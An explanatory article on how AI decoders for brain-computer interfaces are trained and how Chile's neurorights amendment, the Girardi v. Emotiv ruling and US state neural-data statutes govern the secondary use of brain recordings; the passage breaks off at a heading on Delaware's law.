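# Neural data laws and their effect on AI-driven brain-computer interfaces

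## Brain recordings, AI decoders and the idea of neurorights

Neural data are information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, which includes the brain and spinal cord (the central nervous system) and the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body (the peripheral nervous system). Hospitals and laboratories have gathered such data since the first recording from a human scalp in 1924, mostly to diagnose illness or study the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or text for a machine, and some BCIs also stimulate the brain. An AI model called a decoder translates the recorded activity, and it has to be trained on recordings from people.

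The OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) adopted a recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology in 2019, and since 2021 Chile, several US states and UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) have adopted laws or standards to protect neural data. One test of these rules is whether they can stop developers from taking a recording that a patient, a child or a customer gave for one purpose and using it to help build an AI system for another. That depends partly on how the rules are worded and partly on the technology, in particular how much a given sensor picks up and why developers want recordings from so many people.

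### What the sensors record

Recording methods differ mainly in how close the sensor sits to the neurons. Intracortical arrays sit closest. They are sets of tiny electrodes that a surgeon pushes into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They pick up the electrical spikes of neurons and the summed activity of small groups of nearby cells, which is the finest detail available in people. The classic device, the Utah array, has up to 96 electrodes, according to *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech interfaces by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026); the N1 implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024, on 64 flexible threads. Intracortical arrays require brain surgery, and their signal can decay over months or years as the tissue reacts and electrodes fail.

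Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a sheet of electrodes laid on the surface of the brain instead. It is still accurate to the millisecond and covers a larger area, but it cannot distinguish individual neurons. Many ECoG recordings come from patients awaiting surgery, whose doctors placed the electrodes according to clinical need, so no two patients' sheets cover quite the same area.

Brain signals are fainter and blurrier when recorded from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from a wide stretch of cortex, as well as interference from eye movements and muscle twitches that software has to remove. Most consumer devices use EEG, which can fit into a headband or a pair of earbuds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that this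 electrical activity produces. It gets a cleaner signal than EEG, but requires a helmet-like scanner that normally needs a shielded room.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. It covers the whole brain and is good at showing where the brain processes meaning, but blood flow responds over seconds, far too slowly to keep up with speech. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same blood response with light from a wearable cap, so it is also slow.

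Electromyography (EMG) wristbands record the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. They can quickly tell finger movements apart, but they record nothing directly from the brain. Because motor nerves make muscles contract, however, an EMG trace is in a sense a reading of the peripheral nervous system. Sources disagree on whether this makes it neural data, which matters when a statute has to define the term. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) includes EMG, while the consumer guide *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026) limits the category to data from the brain and spinal cord.

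### How a decoder is made

Suppose researchers want to turn the attempted speech of a man who can no longer speak into text. They show him a sentence on a screen, and an implant records activity in the speech areas of his cortex while he tries to say it. Because the researchers chose the sentence, they know what the signal should mean and can use the sentence as its label. Software then cleans the recording and reduces each short slice to a list of numbers, such as the strength of fast activity (70 to 150 cycles a second) at each electrode.

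Training is the search for a rule that leads from the numbers to the labels. The simplest rule, which researchers still use as a baseline, is linear:

ŷ = Wx + b

Here x is the list of measurements for one slice, ŷ is the decoder's guess (say, a score for each speech sound), W is a table of weights that sets how much each electrode counts towards each sound, and b is a constant offset. Training picks the W and b that make

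‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible, where y is the right answer. The first term grows with every wrong guess. The second grows with the size of the weights, which keeps the decoder from latching on to accidents in a small data set; λ sets how much that second term matters.

Current speech decoders replace the linear rule with neural networks that keep track of what came before. Nobody can observe exactly when a silent person begins a particular sound, so one common method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the permitted ways of aligning the sounds with the recording. Training therefore requires the sentence but not its timing. A language model then picks the most likely words for the resulting string of sounds.

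The language model helps a great deal, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that a strong language model can produce fluent sentences from very little neural evidence. They describe open-vocabulary text from EEG as disputed, partly for this reason and partly because some models may have memorised their training sentences.

A decoder produced this way fits one person. Anatomy, electrode placement and the effects of illness vary between people, and the signal drifts even within one person. So each user has to calibrate the system with their own labelled recordings, and usually has to add more later. Calibration can greatly improve accuracy. A review of implanted speech interfaces, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), lists a user with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a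 disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles) whose decoder at first got 9.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The error rate later averaged 2.5% on prompted sentences and 3.7% in conversation.

Calibration is tiring for someone with severe paralysis, and one patient can produce only a limited amount of data. ECoG studies commonly have fewer than 15 participants, each with tens of minutes to several hours of recordings. The obvious remedy is to train the decoder on other people's recordings too. It can learn what human brains have in common from the pooled data, so the new user has to supply only the data specific to their own brain.

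There is decent evidence that training decoders on pooled recordings works. Greg Cogan, Jonathan Viventi and their team at Duke University took high-resolution ECoG recordings from patients who were awake during brain surgery, aligned the activity across individuals and trained one shared decoder on it. Performance improved, and Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* quotes Cogan as saying that a working decoder needed as little as five minutes of a new patient's own recordings. For signals recorded outside the skull, *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports that training on several data sets at once made decoding 2.1 to 2.3 times as accurate. Brain foundation models extend this approach. Developers train these large models on recordings from many people, then adapt them to particular tasks or users. Developers therefore have a continuing reason to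 want other people's recordings, including old ones.

### What decoders could do by late 2026

The strongest result comes from Casey Harrell, an environmental advocate with ALS. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that he has four arrays with 256 electrodes in the part of the left hemisphere that coordinates speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card and colleagues, 2026) reports that over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When the researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In his own conversations, where only he knew what he meant to say, he rated 92% of sentences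 as at least mostly correct. He did not need extensive daily recalibration, according to *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, an essay he wrote with Card. These results come from one person, and other users may not do as well.

ECoG implants also perform well, but with more caveats. One system described in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* turned silent attempts at speech into text and a synthetic voice at 47.5 words a minute, about a second behind the user. Its vocabulary was limited to 1,024 words, and the test sentences had each appeared in the training data almost seven times on average.

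The best-known non-surgical work is Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which reconstructs sentences from the brain activity of people typing them. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, in which 35 healthy volunteers briefly memorised sentences and typed them. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong from MEG and 67% from EEG. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* lowers the MEG figure to 29%. For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each and reached an average word error rate of 39%. This is a larger improvement than the percentages suggest, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. For the best participant, half the sentences had at most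 one wrong word.

Two details of this work matter for the law. The gap between MEG and EEG is wide, and EEG is the one people wear at home. Accuracy in the second version also rose log-linearly with the volume of data, so each doubling of the recordings improved it by roughly the same amount. Nobody knows how long that trend will hold, but while it does, there is a reason to collect more data.

The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that Brain2Qwerty learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), people instead listened to speech in a MEG scanner. Given the timing of each word, the decoder identified 22.3% of words, on a measure that stops common words from dominating the score. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains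 that these systems should not all be ranked together, because choosing among candidate phrases, recovering the gist of a passage and transcribing it exactly are different tasks.

None of this is mind-reading in the ordinary sense. The successful systems depend on a willing person who performs a known task, usually after hours of training recordings. Imagined speech produces weaker and more variable signals than attempted speech, and fMRI decoders recover mostly the gist of what someone has heard or read. Even an implant can mistake what its user intends. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely trigger a speech interface. Lyreskog and colleagues say that the headbands and earbuds on sale typically estimate attention, emotional arousal, mental fatigue and workload. An employer or an insurer might want those estimates,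 so there is still reason for concern even though the devices don't read minds.

### Secondary use and function creep

Future decoders might also extract more from the same brain recording than today's can. In KFF Health News' *States Pass Privacy Laws To Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*, Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's neural data bill, asked "what can you read from it five years from now?"

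Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Function creep is the gradual spread of data or a technology to new purposes without a fresh decision by the people affected. For example, a company might sell an EEG headband for better sleep to customers who agree to let it score their nights. If the company trains a drowsiness detector on the stored recordings two years later, that is secondary use. It becomes function creep when a haulage firm licenses the detector to warn tired drivers, then starts considering the warnings when deciding whom to dismiss, and an army eventually buys the same model to monitor sentries. Each step need not look outrageous, even though nobody asked the headband customers about any of these new uses.

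The haulage firm and the army hold a model but never any customer's EEG, so a rule that governs only the recordings may not apply to them.

Secondary use is sometimes justified. An archive of old hospital EEGs can help detect seizures in patients who never contributed to it. Many of the original patients would presumably be glad, but they are rarely asked. Lyreskog and colleagues tell consumers to watch for privacy policies that allow use "for algorithm training" without a separate opt-in. KFF Health News reports that the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, looked at 30 companies that sell neurotechnology online and found that 29 had access to their customers' brain data with no meaningful limits.

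### The 2017 proposals

The idea that the brain needs its own rights predates these decoders. Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021) traces it to writing from the early 2000s on "cognitive liberty", the freedom to control one's own consciousness. The idea took its present form in two papers in 2017.

The first, in April, came from the bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argue that existing human rights may not be enough, a claim that some human rights lawyers reject, and they propose four:

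- Cognitive liberty protects people from coerced or unconsented use of neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy protects information about a person's brain from unauthorised collection, storage and use.
- Mental integrity protects against unauthorised manipulation of neural activity that causes physical or psychological harm.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual preferences from alteration by others without consent, even where no harm results.

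Mental privacy is the right that bears on the reuse of brain data. Ienca and Andorno think ordinary privacy law fits this data badly because a headset records signals that its wearer neither controls nor notices, so people can't filter what they disclose. They also observe that outsiders can violate mental privacy without intruding into anyone's head, by getting at recordings in a research database or a company's cloud long after they were made. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe had called for the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy", with no exception even for national security, but Ienca and Andorno do not consider the right absolute. They see a prima facie case for compulsory brain scans under a court warrant when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, though they worry about how such scans would affect the right against self-incrimination.

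The second paper appeared in *Nature* that November. Its authors, led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering, had met at Columbia University as the Morningside Group, which included people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) sets out four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (enhancing healthy people's abilities), and bias. It asserts a right to keep one's neural data private, but uses the word "neurorights" for treaty clauses that would protect identity, meaning bodily and mental integrity, and agency, the ability to choose one's actions. Later accounts often credit the group with a list of rights, but that list came after the paper. The Neurorights Foundation, which grew out of Yuste's work, now promotes five rights, which *Neurorights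 vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* gives as mental privacy, personal identity, free will, protection from bias and equitable access to technology that enhances the mind.

The *Nature* paper is more practical on privacy than Ienca and Andorno's. It recommends that neural data be shared only if the person explicitly opts in, after a consent procedure that specifies who will use the data, for what purposes and for how long. It also recommends that companies train models on users' own devices where possible, so that raw recordings never reach a central server. The group wanted strict regulation of the sale, commercial transfer and use of neural data as well, perhaps modelled on laws that forbid the sale of human organs. They thought consent alone was not enough because a company with enough recordings from willing sharers, plus data from sources such as search histories and fitness trackers,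 could draw "good enough" conclusions about people who had refused to share anything.

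## Chile's constitutional protection and the Emotiv judgment

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and its amendment grew directly out of the 2017 proposals. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) traces the amendment to work that Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a senator, began with Rafael Yuste in 2019. In 2020, Girardi and four other senators proposed adding to the constitution the five rights that the Neurorights Foundation promotes. Legislators found it hard to define words such as "mind" and "thoughts", and the final text included none of the five rights.

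### The 2021 amendment

Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), published on 25 October, adds a single paragraph to the end of article 19, number 1, of Chile's constitution, which already protected life and physical and psychological integrity. The paragraph's first sentence requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect those interests. The second requires the legislature to set conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and in doing so to "especially safeguard brain activity, as well as the information derived from it".

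The provision is limited as a rule about data because it does not mention consent, sale or reuse, and leaves them all to a later statute. It also refers only to the brain, so it is doubtful whether it covers an EMG wristband. But because it is part of Article 19, number 1, of the constitution, people in Chile can enforce it without waiting for the legislature. They can do so through a *recurso de protección* (protection action), a fast claim in which a court can order whatever it thinks necessary to end a violation or a threat.

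Nobody in Congress voted against the amendment. The Senate approved the detailed text by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the proposal in general by 143 to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues worry that such broad agreement hid a lack of real analysis. They may be right, but the removal of the contentious parts would also explain the near-unanimous vote.

### The stalled neuroprotection bill

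Congress has not passed the companion bill on neuroprotection that was meant to fill in the details, which also began its passage in 2020. Radu (2025) notes in *Cognitive frontiers* that the Senate approved the bill, which includes rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy. It would require strict and specific informed consent and extend Chile's law on research with human subjects to neurotechnology. Belisario and colleagues say the bill is still pending but unlikely to be revived, because the president has not taken a position on renewing its priority status.

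Critics of the bill objected mainly to its effect on patients. According to Belisario and colleagues' summary of the complaints, the bill defined neurotechnology broadly enough to include deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and brain monitoring during surgery. The bill also barred the use of BCIs on people unable to consent. A stroke patient may not be able to consent in time, and a patient with complete paralysis might need a BCI to express any wish, including the wish to use one. It seems that better drafting could have fixed these problems, but the bill stalled before that happened.

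### Girardi v. Emotiv: the headset and the claim

Girardi himself brought the first case. He had bought an Insight from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells the wireless EEG headset to consumers and researchers. It reached his home on 21 March 2022. To use it, he opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and then installed the company's software, accepting terms and conditions at both steps. He chose the free licence over the paid "PRO" one. The free licence let him record his brain activity but not export the recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud.

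He claimed that this exposed him to risks including re-identification, hacking, sale, surveillance and reuse without his permission. He also relied on Chile's 1999 data protection law, Law 19.628, which required care in handling personal data and let people have their data cancelled or blocked. His most specific complaint was that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a customer closed an account. He asked the courts to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, to stop sales of the Insight until it did so, and to have his own data deleted.

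Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented at each stage, and that he was complaining about hypothetical risks common to any online service. The company said customers could withdraw consent to the processing of their brain data at any time, but that Girardi had never asked to do so and had not answered its emails about deletion.

Emotiv said that it used only fully anonymised data for research, and that it encrypted this data and stored it apart from customers' personal details. Under the 1999 law, information that nobody can associate with an identifiable person counts as statistical data and falls outside the statute. If Emotiv's data met that definition, the company could reuse old recordings for new purposes without anyone's consent. A company that wanted to train a decoder on its customers' EEG could use the same argument.

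The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim on 24 May 2023. Pino Pino (2025) explains in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"* that the judges treated the dispute largely as a matter of contract, reasoning that Girardi had bought a product, agreed to its terms and shown no concrete threat to his rights. They still ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days because the company had said it was willing to.

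### What the Supreme Court decided

The Third Chamber of the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023, in case 105065-2023. It began with the 2021 amendment, which it called a direct mandate of protection. It then cited the right to benefit from science in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and two UNESCO declarations, one on science and one on bioethics. None of these sources contains a detailed rule on reusing a headset recording.

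The court found such a rule in Law 20.120 of 2006, which governs scientific research on human beings. Article 11 requires consent that is prior, express, free and informed. The participant must know the purpose of the research, its risks and the alternatives, and must sign a record. Researchers must ask again if the terms of the study change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor.

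The court therefore rejected the anonymisation defence. It held that Emotiv needed express consent to use the data in research before considering whether anonymised data were free to use. A company could not use information obtained for one purpose for another unless the person knew and approved. Nor could it infer that approval from the terms a customer accepts when buying a device. It needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research.

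The duty to ask for consent is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone worried about secondary use. The judges did not examine whether Emotiv's data were really anonymous, which is uncertain for EEG. On their reasoning they did not have to, because the duty to ask comes first. However, that duty came from a statute about scientific research, and Emotiv had explicitly described its secondary use as research. If its policy had referred to improving products or training algorithms instead, a court would have had to decide whether that was also research on human beings, which this judgment does not settle.

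The court said that the authorities should examine this kind of new technology before anyone sells it, because it opens up a part of life that used to be wholly private. It found that Emotiv had violated article 19, numbers 1 and 4 (integrity and privacy), by selling the Insight headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. It added that the headset lacked a customs certificate.

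The court's orders were narrower than its reasoning. It ordered the Public Health Institute and the customs service to assess the Insight and ensure that its sale, use and data handling complied with the law. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything in its cloud or portals connected with Girardi's use of the device. The court did not grant his requests for a new privacy policy and a halt to sales. It did not mention other customers' recordings or any model that Emotiv might have trained on Girardi's recordings.

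To comply with the deletion order, Emotiv had to find the research copies of Girardi's recordings. It could do so only if they were still linked to him, in which case they were not anonymous in the sense its defence required.

### What happened afterwards

The court-ordered assessment did not change the Public Health Institute's position. Before the appeal court ruled, the institute and the health ministry had both said that the Insight needed no authorisation for sale. Bravo (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, reports that the institute reassessed the headset after the judgment, consulted four outside experts and again concluded that it is not a medical device. The institute also pointed out that the Supreme Court had chosen the wrong agency, because the regional health authority was responsible for enforcing Law 20.120 if it applied.

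Bravo harshly criticizes the judgment, arguing that the court overrode the expert agencies without identifying any error in their work. He also argues that it misunderstood the customs certificate, an import formality that the buyer, in this case Girardi, has to obtain. He goes further and concludes that the judgment's central argument fails, because a headset that is not a medical device cannot be an instrument of research on human beings.

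That last step is unconvincing. A company can do research on recordings from a device of any legal class, and Emotiv told the court that it kept data for that purpose. The institute's finding undermines the court's demand for approval before sale, but it does not seem to affect the ruling on consent.

### Did the result depend on the amendment?

Most of the judgment probably did not depend on the constitutional amendment. The deletion order is the clearest example, since the appeal court had already ordered deletion while rejecting every constitutional argument. Chile's 1999 data law gave people a right to have their data deleted, and Emotiv had offered to comply. The consent ruling rests on the 2006 research law. The right to privacy in article 19, number 4, also predates the amendment, and Congress had added the protection of personal data to it in 2018.

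Pino Pino goes further, arguing that this was never a neurorights case. In his reading, the court mentions the new paragraph without interpreting or relying on it, which leaves an awkwardly argued data protection dispute. He would have rejected the claim, because a protection action requires a concrete effect on the claimant's rights and Girardi showed none. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, a 2024 paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, likewise treats whether neural data are personal data as the central question. Radu, by contrast, describes the judgment as a landmark that upheld neurorights, as do many other accounts. Bravo observes that Girardi and members of his legal team co-wrote one of these accounts, published in *Nature Biotechnology*.

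The amendment may still deserve some credit. Pino Pino himself suggests that it may explain why the judges were so willing to act on abstract risks, and they did start from it. It is also the most likely source of their demand that the authorities examine brain-reading devices before sale, since the older law offered little support for that. Bravo quotes the lawyer Maite Sanz de Galdeano, who considers this precautionary approach the judgment's real contribution because regulation has to be preventive when nobody knows a technology's risks. Bravo answers that the health agencies were not uncertain about the Insight. The amendment may therefore have mainly influenced the precautionary part of the judgment, which had the least practical effect.

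### New rights or old ones

The case is now used as evidence in a wider debate among human rights specialists. According to Radu, some would update the interpretation of existing rights, while others would create new ones.

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz is among the best-known opponents of new rights. His 2022 paper *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* criticises the Neurorights Foundation's list. He worries about rights inflation, in which each added right slightly devalues all the others. He also raises concerns about expertise. Belisario and colleagues quote him as saying that neuroscience is not among the disciplines mainly relevant to debates about human rights, and that knowing how a brain works does not mean knowing how to regulate.

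Belisario and colleagues apply the duplication argument to Chile. The country already had constitutional rights to integrity, privacy and freedom of conscience, laws on consent in research and health care, and a data law that gave its strictest protection to a category of sensitive data. They consider the new paragraph redundant and possibly confusing. They argue that a technology that reads thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy without creating a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the content of the right to life. They also cite the philosopher Pablo López Silva, who objects that talk of neurorights attributes emotions and freedom to the brain, when they belong to the whole person.

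Ienca and Andorno had anticipated the inflation charge in their 2017 paper. They agreed that rights inflation was a real danger, and accepted that a proposed right should have to protect something very important against a common and serious threat, impose only justifiable burdens, and be feasible in most countries. They thought their proposals could meet these criteria. They also pointed to genetics, where international declarations had responded to a new technology with new protections, such as a right not to know one's own genetic information.

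Yuste has replied that existing human rights treaties leave gaps because their drafters did not have neurotechnology in mind. The Chilean senators who worked with him made a similar argument in the message that introduced their amendment. They wrote that a laboratory discovery can have worldwide applications before the law adapts, citing the loss of control over personal data online and the prospect of editing the human genome. They maintained that no existing legal text dealt with what applied science could do to a person's physical and psychological integrity.

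The case for a new right depends largely on whether judges can be trusted to extend existing rights far enough. *Girardi* gives the critics some support, since the court reached most of its decision using a research law from 2006. But the result also depended on luck. The 1999 data law exempted anonymised data, and the research law closed that gap only because of the word Emotiv had chosen for its secondary use. Similarly, in the weapons analogy, new weapons have not changed the right to life, but governments have still found it worth writing specific treaties on chemical weapons and landmines. That is an argument for a detailed statute on neural data, but not necessarily for a new human right. José Muñoz, lead author of the *Nature Biotechnology* article, wants such rules to restrict particular uses.

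### The new data protection law

Chile has a new and detailed data protection statute, but it was not written for neural data. Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024) overhauls the 1999 law and creates a data protection agency. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In November Congress approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, partly because the agency does not yet exist, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the Chamber's vote left the bill ready to become law. The government hopes that the agency will settle how to apply the rules before the new date. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have delayed the statute until December 2027 and left its substantive duties unchanged.

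The law's definition of sensitive data does not name neural data. It covers health data, biometric data, data about the "human biological profile", and information about a person's physical or moral characteristics or private life that reveals such things as beliefs or ethnic origin. An EEG recording could plausibly count as health or biological profile data, but a company selling a headset to improve concentration could contest that. The statute is framed as an application of article 19, number 4, the privacy clause, and does not cite the paragraph on brain activity, although that paragraph calls for legislation.

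Even so, several of its general rules would have helped Girardi:

- **Foreign companies.** The law applies to organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour there, which would include a headset seller in San Francisco.
- **Anonymisation.** Data stop being personal only after an irreversible procedure that leaves nobody able to identify the person. Removing names and keeping them in a separate file is pseudonymisation, and pseudonymised data remain personal.
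- **Purpose limitation.** An organisation may use data only for the purposes it stated at collection, subject to some exceptions.

The exceptions are wide enough to matter for AI training. A company may reuse data for a purpose compatible with the original one, with fresh consent, or where another law allows it. It may also rely on a contract with the person if the new use falls within the contract's aims. Every headset customer has a contract with the seller, so if the terms describe the service as one that "learns from users", the seller can at least argue that training a decoder is among those aims.

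The right to deletion also has a gap. People can demand deletion when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. They cannot demand it where the processing is necessary for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, or for studies in the public interest. Girardi's complaint was about retention for research. The consent rule in Law 20.120 may still block the research itself, but a company could cite the newer statute to refuse deletion, and nobody yet knows how the agency or the courts would reconcile the two.

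The new law separately gives people the right to object to decisions that significantly affect them and are based on automated processing, including those based on profiles that predict health or performance at work. A lorry driver whose employer relied on a drowsiness detector could use this right, but it would not help the people whose recordings were used to train the detector.

### Elsewhere in Latin America

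Few other places in the region have enacted similar protections. Heise's *Consumer protection* cites the Neurorights Foundation, which lists the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul alongside Chile. The state amended its constitution in December 2023 to add a provision on neurotechnology, which does not bind the rest of Brazil.

Elsewhere, most neural data legislation is still at the bill stage. In Colombia, the Senado (2025) published a committee report for the first debate on a bill setting out principles for neuroscience, neurotechnology and human rights. Argentina's more ambitious proposal, the *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), would protect neural data in its own right, alongside mental privacy and cognitive liberty, and regulate technology that can record, decode or alter neural signals.

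The Organization of American States issued a declaration of ten principles in 2023. Radu classes it as soft law, which does not bind national courts or companies. The declaration calls on governments to treat neural data as sensitive personal data and require express and informed consent, which is more explicit than anything in Chile's new data law.

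## What US state laws count as neural data

US states have mostly protected neural data through consumer privacy law rather than their constitutions. Several legislatures added neural data to the list of sensitive data in an existing privacy statute. Companies have stricter duties for sensitive data than for other personal data, such as asking for consent, so a company's obligations depend on whether its recordings fit the statute's definition of neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont, before Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September 2026.

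### The wording of each law

The definitions centre on measuring nervous system activity, but they differ in which nerves they cover and in the exceptions and conditions legislators added. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the first four definitions roughly from broadest (California) to narrowest (Colorado). The table below adds Vermont and Delaware.

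| Law | Term | Whose activity counts | Added words | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | Neural data, as part of "biological data" | Central or peripheral nervous system | A device must be able to process the data; biological data must serve "identification purposes" | August 2024 |
| California SB 1223 | Neural data | Central or peripheral nervous system | "not inferred from nonneural information" | January 2025 |
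| Montana SB 163 | Neurotechnology data | Central or peripheral nervous system | Adds "data associated with neural activity"; excludes "downstream physical effects" | October 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Neural data | Central nervous system only | None | July 2026 |
| Delaware HB 380 | Neural data | Unclear | A separate clause covers some inferences | January 2027 |
| Vermont Act 145 | Neural data | Central nervous system only | None | January 2028 |

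The measurement requirement excludes data such as a person's search history, which may suggest that they are depressed but does not come from measuring a nerve. Victory notes that Connecticut, unlike California, does not expressly exclude inferred data. That omission may have limited effect, because a guess about the brain based on browsing or typing is hard to describe as a measurement of the central nervous system.

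### Central or peripheral nerves

A law that covers peripheral nerves as well as the brain and spinal cord is more likely to apply to an EMG wristband. Read literally, it might also apply to much more, since nerves are involved in almost everything a body does. Victory observes that under some definitions, moving a computer mouse or using a smartwatch could technically produce neural data.

Connecticut and Vermont avoid this problem by covering only the central nervous system. Their definitions fit EEG headsets and BCIs and probably little else. But they probably leave out heart rate, breathing and pupil size, which can also show how someone responds to what they see or hear. Victory also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate data from the central and peripheral nervous systems. For example, the nerve cells that make a forearm muscle contract sit in the spinal cord, so even an EMG trace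 partly reflects the central nervous system.

### Inferences and downstream effects

California's exclusion covers information about the nervous system inferred from non-neural data, such as a guess about brain activity based on typing speed, but not conclusions drawn from neural data, such as a mood score that an app computes from EEG.

Montana excludes "nonneural information", which it defines as information about the downstream physical effects of neural activity. The law names pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples. Montana therefore excludes the physical measurement itself, whereas California excludes the conclusion drawn from it. A reading of pupil size falls outside Montana's definition. To exclude the same reading in California, a lawyer would have to argue that it does not itself measure the peripheral nerves that control the pupil.

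Montana's exclusion also conflicts with another part of its definition, which covers information "captured by neurotechnologies". An EEG headset is a neurotechnology, but it also picks up blinks and muscle twitches, which are motor activity. The exclusion presumably prevails, so a single recording could contain both protected and unprotected information. A company would find it simpler to protect the whole file.

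Other bills have borrowed from these models. *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), a survey by the law firm Cooley, found nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Illinois's SB 2994 used Montana's list of downstream effects. Paired New York bills on data brokers and a California bill on workplace surveillance used California's exclusion. Virginia's HB 654 would instead have made neural data a kind of biometric data.

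A second Illinois bill, HB 5179, covered data that a "neural device" can record, but defined such a device as one capable of modifying how the central nervous system responds to its environment. Under that definition, a headband that only records EEG might not qualify as a neural device.

### Conditions that narrow the protection

Colorado defines neural data broadly. The definition includes data from peripheral nerves and does not exclude inferences, and its requirement that a device can process the data hardly narrows it. But Colorado protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which it limits to data "used or intended to be used" for identification. Victory takes this condition to apply to neural data and concludes that the law may cover few consumer recordings, if any, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. On that reading, the law would protect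 recordings from a headset that recognises its owner by their brain activity, but not those from a headband that scores their sleep.

That would be a strange result for the first state law on neural data. The statute defines neural data separately and includes them in biological data, so a regulator could instead argue that all neural data qualify, whatever their use. This reading fits the bill's apparent purpose, though Victory's is closer to the wording of the identification clause. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing note for state legislators, quotes that clause but does not treat it as a limit. Alabama's HB 263, one of the 2026 bills, avoided the problem by listing neural data alongside biological data.

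California's condition comes from the wider privacy act that SB 1223 amended. Under that act, the stricter rules for sensitive information apply only when a company uses that information to infer characteristics about a consumer. An app that scores attention clearly does this. A company that uses old recordings only to train a decoder could argue that it is learning a general pattern and inferring nothing about the people who supplied them. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed. If it did, the stricter rules would not apply to this reuse, even though the recordings would still count as neural data.

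Montana's legislators covered neural data by amending the Genetic Information Privacy Act, which places duties on "entities", meaning organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. A headset company that never handles DNA may therefore have no duties under the law, even though its recordings fit the definition of neural data. Victory suspects that legislators carried the old wording over by accident. Illinois's SB 2994 also amended a genetic privacy act, but extended it to organisations that sell consumer neurotechnology or that collect, use or analyse the resulting data.

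### Delaware's clause on inferences

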